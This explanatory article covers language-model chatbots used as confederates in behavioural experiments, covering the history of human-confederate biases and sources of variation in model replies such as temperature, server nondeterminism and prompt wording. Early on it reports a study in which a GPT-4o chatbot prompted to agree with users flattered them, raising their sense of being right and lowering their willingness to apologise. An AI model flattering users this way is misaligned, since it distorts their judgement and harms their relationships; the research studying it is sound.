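# Language-model confederates as a hidden source of variance in human-AI interaction experiments

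## What is a language-model confederate, and why do experimenters use one?

In behavioural research, a confederate is someone who takes part in an experiment on the researcher's instructions and whose behaviour participants respond to. For decades confederates were people, and participants often took them for fellow volunteers. Researchers now also use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as confederates. A language-model confederate is a language model in this role, whether or not participants know it is a machine.

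In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with 800 people. Each participant recalled a real quarrel from their own life, such as one over leaving a sibling off a party's guest list, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Every chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o with one of two system prompts, which are written instructions from the researchers that participants do not see. The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes both prompts in full. One told the model to view the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other told it to view them as the opposite. The prompts are otherwise the same. Both ask for a polite and empathic tone, forbid unrequested advice and end the chat after eight turns.

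Participants then filled in a questionnaire with seven-point scales. Those who had talked with the agreeing chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.75).

The researchers randomly assigned which prompt each participant's chatbot used. People who enjoy flattery were therefore as likely to land in one group as in the other, so the researchers can interpret the one-point gap as an effect of the chatbot. Strictly, the gap estimates an assignment effect, which is the average effect of being assigned to a condition, whatever conversation then takes place.

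The prompt is only part of what a participant interacts with. "GPT-4o" is a product name, and the model sold under that name has changed over time. Cheng and colleagues measured how often commercial models side with their users. They used the GPT-4o of 20 November 2024 and noted that it predates an update that drew public complaints for excessive flattery. The version matters a good deal in a study of flattery. A snapshot is one dated, fixed version of a model. The implementation is the full specification of the partner, made up of the snapshot, the system prompt, the settings and the chat interface. The settings include the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word).

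### What the confederate stands for

The same chat window can support quite different claims, depending on whom or what the model represents.

A language-model confederate may pose as a person. Henning and Camerer (2026), in *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science*, suggest testing how trust in a teammate changes with the teammate's personality, and say that fairly free conversation helps hide that the teammate is not human. Cheng and colleagues used a more limited form of this deception in a separate experiment with 801 people. Each participant read a single reply about an imagined quarrel. AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it and others that an AI had. The supposed author made no significant difference to how right participants felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. One short text is easier to pass off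 as human than a conversation in which the participant can ask anything, so the result is weak evidence about whether people would believe a longer deception.

In other studies the model appears openly as an AI, as it did in the quarrel experiment. In *Using customized, conversational AI agents in leadership and management research*, Becker, de Jong and colleagues (2026) gave 172 participants an "AI leader" named Charlie, whose portrait showed a robot. Participants wrote a social media post while chatting with Charlie, which then graded the post to set their bonus. One system prompt asked for nine techniques of charismatic speech, including metaphors and contrasts, and the other asked for a logical, neutral style. Participants with the charismatic Charlie earned 38% more. Charlie's own grades determined that figure, so the charismatic prompt may have led to more lenient grading as well as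 better posts. A human judge who did not know the conditions also preferred the charismatic group's posts, but by a smaller margin (0.38 standard deviations, compared with 0.70 in Charlie's grades).

Becker and colleagues read this result both as research "on AI", about how employees react to an artificial boss, and as research "with AI", about charismatic leadership in general, with the model playing a leader who would normally be human. The second reading also depends on people responding to a leader openly presented as a machine roughly as they would to a person.

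A confederate can also stand in for an unreleased system. The Marketing Science Institute's short research recap *Improving Human-Chatbot Interactions* recommends that managers use experiments with language-model confederates to test customer chatbots before deployment. A study of whether people could supervise an AI more capable than any now available would likewise use a present-day model to play the future one. Its value would depend on how closely the stand-in resembles the eventual system, which nobody could check at the time of the study.

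Some researchers use language models in place of human subjects, a popular use that does not make the model a confederate. They give the model a short persona (an age, a political identity, an experimental condition) and collect its answers as data. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) calls these "silicon samples", and *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) has the related term in its title. Henning and Camerer also treat substitutes for human subjects as a separate application. A confederate's words are part of the treatment, and the data come from the human who reads them. According to *How to Use AI in Experimental and Survey Research*, a guide that the university laboratory WULab wrote for its own researchers, AI bots can serve as "dummy" players when only one side's reaction is of interest.

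*Participant Interactions with Artificial Intelligence* uses the term more narrowly, listing "conversation partner" and "research confederate" as separate uses of a language model. Under the broader definition given above, a conversation partner that follows the researcher's instructions is also a confederate.

### The case for a standardised partner

Four terms describe what such an experiment can get right or wrong. Internal validity is the degree to which the difference between the conditions caused the difference in outcomes. External validity is the degree to which the finding holds for other people, settings and partners. Construct validity is how well the researcher's names for the treatments and measures match what these actually consist of. Replicability is the likelihood that others who repeat the procedure with new participants will get the same result.

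The name of an experimental condition can differ from what the confederate was instructed to do. Cheng and colleagues call their disagreeing chatbot "non-sycophantic", but they prompted it to assume the participant was in the wrong, whatever the participant had done. In the debriefing, they described the two models as agreeing and disagreeing. Random assignment protects the comparison between these models, whatever they are called. But the size of the difference between a flattering adviser and a neutral one remains unknown, because no participant talked with a neutral one. A larger sample would not resolve this, because the problem is one of construct validity.

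The argument for controlling the partner is older than language models. Bombari, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2015), in *Studying social interactions through immersive virtual environment technology*, made it for virtual humans, computer-generated figures that a participant can meet through a headset. In any encounter, each person's behaviour is partly a response to the other's. People tend to smile back at a smiling partner, for example. If a researcher wants to know why some people are warmer than others, and has each participant talk with a different stranger, the warmth observed will depend on both the participant's disposition and the stranger's behaviour. The researcher could measure the stranger's behaviour and adjust for it statistically, but Bombari and colleagues think this is a poor remedy, because the influence runs through words and body language at once, many of the cues are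 subtle, and it is unclear which of them to measure. They prefer to have the partner behave in exactly the same way with everyone, so that the remaining differences must come from the participants.

With older methods, researchers had to choose between a realistic partner and a uniform one. A trained human confederate offers a real encounter but cannot keep every facial expression constant. A vignette, which describes a partner whom the participant only imagines meeting, is identical for everyone but much less like a conversation. Bombari and colleagues argued that virtual humans combine the realism of the confederate with the uniformity of the vignette and make studies easier to replicate. In one experiment they describe, participants gave a persuasive speech to a virtual audience while the researchers varied the picture on the wall. Women spoke better when it showed Hillary Clinton or Angela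 Merkel than when it showed a man or when there was no picture. The audience's body language was the same for every speaker, so it could not account for the difference.

An audience can behave identically for every participant because its members don't have to answer questions. Virtual humans were weak at conversation, and Bombari and colleagues listed smoother communication with participants among the remaining challenges.

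Language models meet that challenge because they can respond to almost anything a participant types. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) presents this as the method's main attraction because researchers can watch persuasion and resistance develop in an exchange, whereas a static message allows no clarification or reply. The software also stores every word, and running the model costs very little. In one online experiment, Becker and colleagues paid $0.34 in model fees for 1,066 messages from 191 participants.

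Garvey and Blanchard (2025) make the best-known case for language-model confederates in *Generative AI as a Research Confederate*, which presents a framework and a toolkit called LUCID (LLM-Unified Confederate for Interactive Dialogue). They say that LUCID lets researchers configure a chatbot's behaviour, randomise conditions, capture complete transcripts and sustain a behavioural manipulation throughout a conversation. Blanchard, Duani and colleagues (2025) explain the mechanism in *New Tools, New Rules*. The participant types into a chat window inside a survey on Qualtrics, a common questionnaire platform. After each message, the software sends the whole conversation to the model, which retains nothing between requests, and displays the reply. Cheng and colleagues used LUCID for their quarrel experiment. Other groups have since built comparable tools, including Simple Chat, which *Facilitating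 the Integration of LLMs* (2025) presents as a way to combine realistic live conversation with strong experimental control.

Henning and Camerer describe AI agents as "highly controlled 'confederates'" whose attributes a researcher can vary one at a time, and they expect this to isolate human biases and preferences more precisely than has ever been possible. Their position paper reports no experiment that tests this. In a passage on using models to classify text, they relay a warning that a model's output can vary from run to run and depend heavily on the phrasing of the prompt. They do not apply the warning to confederates, though a confederate's replies come from the same kind of process.

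Qu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Epitome*, make similar claims for a larger platform, on which several AI agents can talk with human participants at once. They say Epitome allows precise control of variables in complex social situations and standardises measurement. It also packages the design, stimuli, settings and analysis into templates that other laboratories can reuse. Sharing a template helps because other laboratories no longer have to guess the original prompt. However, the template reproduces only the model's input, not the output that participants read.

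Researchers in this literature use "standardised" in two senses. Bombari and colleagues meant that the partner behaves the same way with every participant. Their whole argument depends on this, because only then do the remaining differences come from the participants. A language-model confederate is standardised in the sense that it receives the same instructions with every participant. Its behaviour can still differ, and must, since a partner that ignored what people said would be no better than a vignette. This responsiveness makes the method attractive, but it is in tension with the argument that researchers use to justify the method.

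Some of the variation occurs even when participants say the same thing. Blanchard and colleagues built a chatbot to interview 503 people about how they buy fresh produce. As a check, they typed the same opening answer into two separate sessions, saying that they pick what they like and make sure it has no defects. In one session, the chatbot asked how they judge whether something is free of defects. In the other, it asked more broadly what qualities they look for in fresh produce. Both questions suit the study, and a human interviewer might have asked either. But each reply influences the participant's next answer, which influences the chatbot's next reply, and Blanchard and colleagues warn that small differences may accumulate until participants have had quite different experiences. Their single pair of replies shows that sessions can diverge, but not how far they diverge or whether this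 alters any result.

The quarrel experiment has the same tension. Cheng and colleagues write in the preprint that they set the chatbot's stance by prompt to ensure "consistent manipulation across participants", but a few pages earlier they list live conversations "taking different directions" among the factors they could not control. Both statements are true. The 800 participants were assigned to one of two system prompts, but each had a different conversation, so there were about as many treatments as people if the conversation counts as the treatment.

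## What went wrong when the confederates were human?

Experiments with human confederates faced the same tension decades earlier. A researcher would give one person the same instructions for every session and treat that person's half of the conversation as a constant. In *Language in dialogue*, Kuhlen and Brennan (2012) reviewed experiments on how people speak and listen in conversation, and argued that this practice can distort the behaviour the researcher wants to study. They raised four concerns. A biased confederate knows what the researcher hopes to find and unintentionally steers participants towards it. A covert confederate pretends to be an ordinary participant, and participants who realise this may behave differently. A know-it-all confederate knows more about the task than someone in that role should. A scripted confederate recites prepared lines regardless of what the participant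 has just said.

### The biased confederate

An expectancy effect occurs when the expectations of a researcher or confederate change how participants behave. Most of the evidence on this bias concerns experimenters, the people who greet participants and run the session. Confederates can introduce the same bias because they also act for the researcher and often know the hypothesis.

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal became known for studying these effects. *Expectations as Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a chapter he wrote with Ralph Rosnow, describes the task that many of the experiments used. Participants looked at photographs of faces and rated how successful each person seemed. The researchers led some experimenters to expect high ratings and others to expect low ones. All the experimenters read the same instructions aloud, but participants' ratings tended to match what their experimenter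 expected. A screen between experimenter and participant halved the effect. John Adair and J. S. Epstein tape-recorded experimenters giving the instructions. New participants who heard only the tapes shifted their ratings as much as those who had met the experimenters, so tone of voice was enough to convey the expectation.

Experimenters' expectations can affect results as much as a physical treatment. J. R. Burnham gave 23 experimenters one rat each to run through a T-shaped maze. About half the rats had lost part of their brain to surgery and the rest had undergone a sham operation, but Burnham mislabelled some rats of each kind. The label changed the rats' performance by 1.02 standard deviations and the surgery changed it by 0.79. Both differences come mostly from the intact rats with a correct label, which scored 58.3 on a standardised scale, while the other three groups scored between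 46.5 and 49.0. Low expectations seem to have worsened the performance of intact rats, but high expectations did little to improve that of injured ones. These estimates are rough because the experiment used so few animals.

Rosenthal and Rubin (1978), in *Interpersonal expectancy effects*, combined 345 experiments from eight areas of research. The average expectancy effect was smallest in laboratory interviews, at 0.14 standard deviations, and these are probably the closest of the eight areas to a conversation with a confederate. It was largest in animal learning, at 1.73, and the median across the areas was 0.70. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

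These numbers came out of a long dispute. Holtz (2021) recounts in *From Experimenter Bias Effects To the Open Science Movement* that Theodore Barber and others repeated the early experiments and mostly found no significant effect. Rosenthal replied that a significant result and a nonsignificant one may not differ significantly from each other. He also pooled the studies, using techniques later known as meta-analysis, and argued that together they still pointed to an effect. Holtz adds that the effect was probably smaller than in Rosenthal's first experiments. Barber dismissed the replies as "invalid arguments" and "post-mortem analyses".

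Another objection was that researchers might have left null results unpublished. Rosenthal and Rubin calculated that it would take more than 65,000 such studies to reduce the combined evidence to bare statistical significance. This is a strong argument that some effect exists, provided the missing studies average zero effect, but it does not establish the effect's size. Doctoral dissertations are a better guide to size because they are less likely to go unseen when they find a null result. Their median effect was 0.38, compared with 0.82 in all the other studies. Studies with specific safeguards against cheating and recording errors had a median of 0.48. An effect of 0.4 to 0.5 therefore seems a more reasonable summary than 0.70, though no single figure describes eight such different areas well.

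The size of an expectancy effect also depends on the outcome measured. In research on teachers' expectations of their pupils, Raudenbush (1984) cites a review by Smith in which the average effect was 0.38 standard deviations on achievement but only 0.16 on IQ. Raudenbush and A. S. Bryk later analyzed 18 experiments and found the effect less likely when teachers already knew the pupils. A confederate normally meets strangers, and so has no earlier impression to counteract the expectation.

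### An effect that depended on the experimenter

Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, asked whether expectancy effects could explain a famous finding in social psychology. In 1996 John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows had reported that people walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences that contained words about old age, a kind of influence psychologists call priming. The assistant who timed the walks with a stopwatch did not know who had seen those words, but the experimenter who handed out the sentences could easily have known.

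Doyen and colleagues first repeated the study with 120 students in Brussels. They timed the walk with hidden infrared sensors, and participants took their sentences out of envelopes so that the four experimenters could not tell who had which version. Students who had seen the old-age words took 6.27 seconds to walk the 9.75 metres, and the others took 6.39 seconds. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one the original theory predicted.

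The researchers recruited 50 new participants and ten new experimenters for a second experiment. In an hour-long briefing, they persuaded half the experimenters that the old-age words would make people walk more slowly, and the other half that the words would make people walk faster. To reinforce the belief, they secretly sent each experimenter a first participant who was a confederate and behaved as predicted. This time the experimenters could see which version of the sentences each participant had, but they all still followed a strict script.

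The priming effect now appeared, but only when the experimenter expected it. When experimenters expected slowness, primed participants took 6.95 seconds and unprimed participants 6.52, a significant difference. When experimenters expected speed, the times were 6.07 and 6.01 seconds, which did not differ significantly.

| Experimenter expected primed participants to walk | Timed by | Primed | Unprimed |
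|---|---|---|---|
| More slowly | Sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| More slowly | Experimenter's stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster | Sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Faster | Experimenter's stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

The experimenters had also timed each walk with a stopwatch, because the researchers had told them the sensors were unreliable. Those who expected primed participants to walk faster timed them as more than half a second faster than the rest, but the sensors recorded no such difference. Expectations had therefore affected the participants in one group and the measurements in the other, and a study that relied on stopwatches would have mistaken both effects for priming.

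Doyen and colleagues do not think the experimenters' beliefs explain everything, because primed participants were no faster than unprimed ones even when the experimenters expected them to be. They suggest that the priming words and the experimenter's behaviour must both encourage the same response. They did not record what the experimenters did differently, so we can only guess how the experimenters' beliefs influenced the participants.

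The results also call for caution because the researchers assigned beliefs to just ten experimenters but analysed the data as though they had 50 independent participants. They justified this by testing whether participants who shared an experimenter behaved alike. The intraclass coefficient, which measures this resemblance, was very low and not significantly different from zero. But with only five participants per experimenter, such a test can easily miss a real resemblance. This matters most for another of their findings, that participants overall walked more slowly for experimenters who expected slowness (6.75 seconds, compared with 6.04), because it effectively compares five experimenters with five others.

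The spread of the walking times is also odd. The standard deviations were between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds, compared with 1.1 and 2.2 in the first experiment, and Doyen and colleagues do not discuss the difference. If people had varied as much as before, a gap of 0.43 seconds between groups of about a dozen would have been indistinguishable from chance variation. The experiment is some evidence that a strict script does not prevent expectancy effects, but it does not give a reliable estimate of their size.

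The standard remedy is blinding, which means keeping the person who deals with participants from knowing their condition. In *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013) had someone with no other part in the study fold the word puzzles, tape them shut and shuffle them. Participants drew one from a box and opened it alone. The experimenter waited outside for a bell, then stayed in the doorway until the participant confirmed that the puzzle was face down. With these precautions, Harris and colleagues found no sign of the priming effect they were trying to replicate.

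Confederates often cannot work blind, because their behaviour is the treatment. A confederate told to be cold to half the participants has to know which participants those are. *Expectations as Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* lists other precautions, including observing the experimenters and using more of them, so that each sees fewer participants and has less opportunity to learn how to influence them. It also recommends less contact between experimenter and participant, and raises the prospect that computers might one day remove the experimenter from the room.

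### The covert confederate

The hypnosis researcher Martin Orne noticed that people finishing his experiments would ask, "Did I ruin the study?" He concluded that they had been trying to work out what he wanted and provide it. He introduced the term "demand characteristics" for cues that let participants guess a study's purpose and act on the guess.

Orne tested the idea by inventing a symptom of hypnosis. He arranged a demonstration for one class of students in which hypnotised people went rigid in their dominant hand, and told the class that this was a standard reaction. A second class saw hypnosis without the symptom. An experimenter then hypnotised volunteers from both classes without knowing which class each came from. Five of the nine volunteers from the first class went rigid in the dominant hand alone, and none from the second class did.

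People will do things for an experiment that they would otherwise question. Orne asked some acquaintances for a favour and others to take part in a brief experiment, and when they agreed, he told them to do five push-ups. The first group asked why, and the second asked where. Irwin Silverman found that students who read a 250-word argument for televised lectures were more easily persuaded if they knew they were subjects in an experiment. Participants in a persuasion study can therefore agree for reasons that have little to do with the argument.

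Recognising a confederate gives a participant a large clue about the experiment, so researchers have worked hard to disguise confederates. Kuhlen and Brennan describe confederates who arrive late on purpose, ask for the instructions again and make deliberate mistakes. Some experimenters pretend to draw lots for roles they have already assigned.

Participants sometimes detect the deception. In a replication of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, where confederates give plainly wrong answers to see whether the participant will go along with them, between 39% and 61% of subjects guessed the purpose of the procedure. In a 2002 conversation study by Dale Barr and Boaz Keysar, 47% of participants identified their partner as a confederate. But in *Variation in Interactive Gestures by Visual Occlusion and Topic Complexity*, Williamson, Kinsey and Piasecki (2026) trained a confederate for 48 conversations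 of 28 minutes each, and no participant reported realising that their partner was a confederate.

These figures depend heavily on how the researcher asks. Barr and Keysar offered money for correctly guessing whether the partner was a confederate or an ordinary participant. People answering at random would be right about half the time, so the 47% may include very little real detection. But participants who get no reward for reporting a suspicion may keep it to themselves out of politeness or lack of interest, so a rate of zero does not prove that no one was suspicious.

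Barr and Keysar found no difference between the data from participants who had identified the confederate and the data from those who had not, and kept both sets. Kuhlen and Brennan take this as a sign that disguise may be unnecessary in studies of ordinary communication. This evidence is weak if many of the participants who identified the confederate were guessing. Kuhlen and Brennan's broader distinction between kinds of study is more persuasive. Asch's experiment no longer works once the participant knows that the others were told to give wrong answers, but people can follow directions from a known laboratory assistant much as they would from anyone else.

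### The know-it-all confederate

People usually leave out what their listener already knows. A confederate who has done the same task dozens of times may therefore change what participants say, even if the confederate doesn't know the hypothesis and the participants suspect nothing.

Kuhlen and Brennan's main example is a 1987 study by Brown and Dell, which tested whether speakers adapt their sentences to a particular listener. Participants retold short stories in which a character used either a typical tool, such as a knife for a stabbing, or an unusual one, such as an ice pick. Some listeners had a picture that showed the tool and others did not. If speakers adapt, they should mention an ice pick more often to a listener who cannot see it. Speakers mentioned unusual tools more often than typical ones, but the listener's picture made no difference. Brown and Dell concluded that speakers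 begin with what is easiest for themselves and consider the particular listener only afterwards.

The listeners, however, were two confederates who between them heard the same stories over 80 sessions, so they soon knew the stories better than the speakers did. Lockridge and Brennan (2002), in *Addressees' needs influence speakers' early syntactic choices*, ran nearly the same experiment with listeners who were ordinary participants and had never heard the stories. This time, speakers whose listeners had no picture were more likely to mention the unusual tool, to mention it in the same clause as the action, and to introduce it as something new ("an ice pick" rather than "the ice pick").

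The likely explanation is that speakers adjust as they go to a listener's nods, murmurs and puzzled looks. A confederate who already knows about the ice pick has no reason to look puzzled, with or without a picture. In other experiments, people told stories less vividly to a listener whom the researcher had secretly distracted with another task, which supports the general point. But Brown and Dell did not measure their confederates' reactions, which had looked natural to the experimenter, so nobody can check whether this is what happened. Brennan co-wrote both the replication and the review that relies on it.

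Later work shows that a confederate listener does not always have this effect. Grigoroglou and Papafragou (2016), in *Are children flexible speakers?*, asked 24 adults to describe short films of events, such as someone watering plants from a hat, to a confederate. The adults mentioned the tool 64% of the time when she could not see the film and 47% of the time when she could, and Grigoroglou and Papafragou point out that this difference appeared even with a confederate. When she could not see the film, she sat behind an opaque barrier that made this obvious to the speaker and hid her face, so she had fewer ways to reveal that she knew the films. This fits Kuhlen and Brennan's account, in which the harm comes from what a confederate knows and reveals, not from the use of a confederate in itself.

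They apply the same reasoning to a disagreement about whether listeners who hear an ambiguous phrase immediately rule out objects that the speaker cannot know about. In a 1998 experiment by Keysar and colleagues, a recording in the participant's earphones drew attention to a picture that only the participant could see, such as a bird. A confederate posing as another participant then asked about a picture both people could see, such as an aeroplane: "Its wings, what color are they?" Participants took longer to look at the aeroplane when the bird was a possible answer. Keysar and colleagues concluded that people first interpret language from their own point of view.

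Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003) came to the opposite conclusion in *The effects of common ground and perspective on domains of referential interpretation*. Their participants arranged shapes on a display while a confederate, out of sight, gave instructions that could fit more than one shape. From early on, participants looked more at shapes that both people knew about than at an identical shape that only the participant could see.

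Hanna and colleagues introduced their confederate openly as a laboratory assistant, while Keysar's team hid their confederate's role. Kuhlen and Brennan doubt that this explains the results, because it should have had the reverse effect. Participants could have assumed that a known assistant knew everything, and so ignored her point of view. Kuhlen and Brennan put more weight on what the confederates knew. Keysar's confederate could hear the supposedly private recording, in order to time the question, and so knew when the question would be ambiguous. Hanna's confederate did not know about the hidden shapes. Keysar and colleagues had checked the pause before the question as a possible giveaway and found no significant difference, but they had not checked tone or emphasis.

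The tasks also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the confederate's knowledge. The results are closer than the conclusions suggest, because the hidden shapes did interfere to some extent in Hanna and colleagues' experiment. Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008), in *The Role Of Perspective In Identifying Domains Of Reference*, later found that listeners use shared knowledge from the earliest moments. This favours Hanna's side of the theoretical dispute, but it does not show that an over-informed confederate caused the earlier result. *Visual world studies of conversational perspective taking* disputes a related explanation, that results conflict because some studies allow more interaction than others, noting that shared knowledge can strongly affect what listeners anticipate even in a study with no interaction. The storytelling experiments are much better evidence for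 the know-it-all problem, since they differed in little except the listener.

### The scripted confederate

A script keeps the confederate's words the same for everyone, so neither bias nor inside knowledge can alter them. But tone and timing can still vary, as the photo-rating experiments showed, and prepared lines may sound wooden. Kuhlen and Brennan's more serious objection is that scripted speech does not respond to the other person.

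Many survey organisations have interviewers read every question exactly as written, so that all respondents receive the same question. But respondents understand questions more accurately when interviewers can depart from the script to clear up confusion. Two people can interpret the same wording differently, so an interviewer may need to vary the wording for both to understand the question in the same way.

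Two experiments by Sarah Brown-Schmidt in 2009 suggest that the loss of responsiveness can change a result. They built on work by Charles Metzing and Brennan, in which a confederate and a participant arranged a set of objects and settled on a name for each. The participant was slow to find an object if the same confederate later used a new name for it for no apparent reason, but not if a different confederate did. Listeners evidently remember who agreed to which name. Brown-Schmidt found a similar pattern with live confederates. She then played recordings of those confederates to new participants, who heard the same words and voices but had nobody to talk to, and the pattern disappeared. These participants responded faster to familiar names whoever was speaking.

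### What Kuhlen and Brennan recommend

Kuhlen and Brennan still think confederates are useful, especially when a study needs unusual behaviour or rare forms of speech, which might take thousands of natural conversations to collect. They advise against using one merely to halve the number of participants to recruit.

When a confederate is necessary, Kuhlen and Brennan recommend scripting only the critical points and basing those lines on things people have said in real conversations. A good model is Metzing and Brennan's experiment, in which the confederates had to use particular names for the target objects but otherwise talked freely and answered questions. The names were in a booklet that also showed where the objects should go, so participants had an innocent explanation for any glance at the page. Recordings are acceptable for studying how a listener analyses a sentence, but risky for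 studying communication. A confederate can also follow fixed rules for responding to whatever the participant says, although the conversation will be only as natural as the rules.

The confederate's role matters as much as the script. Convincing lines are easier to prepare for someone who asks questions or gives instructions than for someone who reacts, and Kuhlen and Brennan consider the listener's role particularly risky. If the confederate must listen, they advise giving the confederate something to find out, such as which of several pictures the participant is describing. The confederate should know as little as possible about the hypothesis and the current condition, but should have the knowledge that participants would expect of someone in that role. Kuhlen and Brennan think this makes a confederate in a study of ordinary conversation more believable than an elaborate disguise would,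 partly because people who are trying to hide something are more likely to reveal it.

Sometimes an ordinary participant can replace a confederate. To study how people talk to an inattentive listener, a researcher can secretly give a real participant a second task instead of asking an actor to look bored. Kazuo Mori and Miho Arai reproduced Asch's situation without confederates by showing members of a group different versions of the same image, so that those who gave the wrong answer believed it.

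Kuhlen and Brennan also ask researchers to report what the confederate knew, how many sessions they took part in, and what training and script they had. They suggest that confederates write down any slips or odd moments after each session and say at the end what they thought the experiment was about. If one confederate represents an entire social group, participants may be responding to that individual, so Kuhlen and Brennan pass on the advice to use several and include the confederate as a variable in the analysis. Many published studies fall well short of these recommendations, and those with confederate listeners often omit even the instructions the listener received.

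## Where does the variation in a language-model partner come from?

A human confederate may be livelier on some days than on others, and another person would have played the same role differently from the start. Researchers can see the day-to-day changes by comparing the confederate's sessions, but they can find out how much depended on the person only by hiring someone else.

Language-model confederates vary in the same two ways. Conversation-level variation arises separately in each conversation, for example because the software picks words partly by chance. Implementation-level variation is the difference between reasonable implementations, such as those that use different models or word the same instructions differently. Transcripts from a study with one implementation contain plenty of conversation-level variation but no information about implementation-level variation, because every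 participant talked to the same implementation.

### Chance in the choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time. It first gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from one run to the next, give it in this form:

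$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, $z_i$ is its score and $T$ is the temperature. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the first has a probability of 73% and the second 27%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are 88% and 12%. Temperatures above 1 bring the two probabilities closer together. The software draws a random number to pick a token, adds the token to the text and calculates new scores for the next position. Researchers can often narrow the choice further with a setting called top-p. As Blanchard and colleagues explain, the model then samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold, such as 80%.

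Many of these draws hardly matter because several tokens would continue the sentence equally well, but others determine which action the model takes. In Hydari and Iqbal's worked example, which uses invented scores, a customer-service agent can look up the customer's order, pass the case to someone else, ask a question or refuse the request. Looking up the order has the highest score, and the agent does so 87% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 64% at 1 and 45% at 2.

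The model's random draws are new in every conversation, so they produce variation between conversations. The temperature is part of the implementation and is the same for all participants. If another laboratory repeats the study at a higher temperature, its partner will give unlikely replies more often. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues point out in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* that some recent models, including GPT-5, no longer let users set the temperature.

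The random numbers come from an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called a seed. With the same seed, model, text and computing conditions, the reply will therefore be identical. Fixing the seed helps researchers check a transcript afterwards, but it does not make the partner uniform in a live experiment, because participants type different messages.

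### Why a temperature of zero does not fix the replies

The formula divides by the temperature, so it does not work at a temperature of zero. Software usually handles that setting by taking the highest-scoring token every time. With no random draw, the same conversation should always get the same reply, but often it doesn't.

A language model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test in which one of the Qwen3 models received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model gave 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

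The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because 0.1 is too small to register beside 10²⁰. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. The scores a model computes for possible next tokens depend on many sums, and how the software splits them up depends partly on how many users' messages it is processing together. That number depends on how busy the server is, so the reply a participant receives can depend on how many other people are using the service. The effect on any score is tiny, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token.

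A language model's replies to the same prompt can vary because the number of messages processed at once affects the order in which the computer adds numbers. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations to remove this effect, all 1,000 replies came out identical. Engineers had often blamed the variation on parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that this plays no part when a model generates text.

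Rounding can change a model's answers as well as its wording. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and type of graphics processors also affect replies. The problem is worse in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, because a small early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

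Server load changes from minute to minute, so its effects can differ between conversations. Hardware is part of the implementation if a laboratory runs the model on its own machines, but a commercial provider may send successive messages in the same conversation to different machines.

Software that prevents these differences is slower, though the gap is closing. Thinking Machines Lab's version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26, an increase of about 62%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the increase at about 34% after further work by another team, and Xin and colleagues have since reported 4% to 17% on a related measure of speed. In January 2026, before that last improvement, *LLM-42* (2026) suggested that the slowdown might explain why the method was still used mostly for debugging and verification.

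Rounding is a minor source of variation in most experiments with confederates, because deliberate sampling at an ordinary temperature changes replies far more. Rounding matters mainly to researchers who set the temperature to zero and assume that two participants who typed the same words read the same reply.

### The wording of the system prompt

Everyone in a condition gets the same system prompt, so its wording is an implementation-level source of variation. A researcher can run the prompt a hundred times and find that the partner behaves consistently, but those runs don't show whether another wording would have made it behave differently.

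*When Stability Fails* (2026) gave several models the same table of biology results and asked them to list the top 20 genes, using two similarly worded prompts. For some models, repeating either prompt produced very stable lists, but the lists differed substantially between prompts. The overlap ranged from almost complete to minimal, depending on the model. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may have been responding to a real difference in the instructions. But a researcher who wrote either prompt would probably have regarded the other as equivalent.

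*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured sensitivity to wording on a larger scale. The researchers altered questions in standard tests without changing the correct answers, and looked for the most damaging alteration of each kind. Averaged over six multiple-choice tests, the worst paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by only 0.4 points, while the worst change to individual words, such as a typo or a misplaced space, lowered it by 6.5 points. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 and 9.3 points respectively. The researchers estimate that such alterations can account for up to half of the variation in a model's performance. They treat their estimates as upper limits because they ran each question once and could not separate the effect of the wording from chance.

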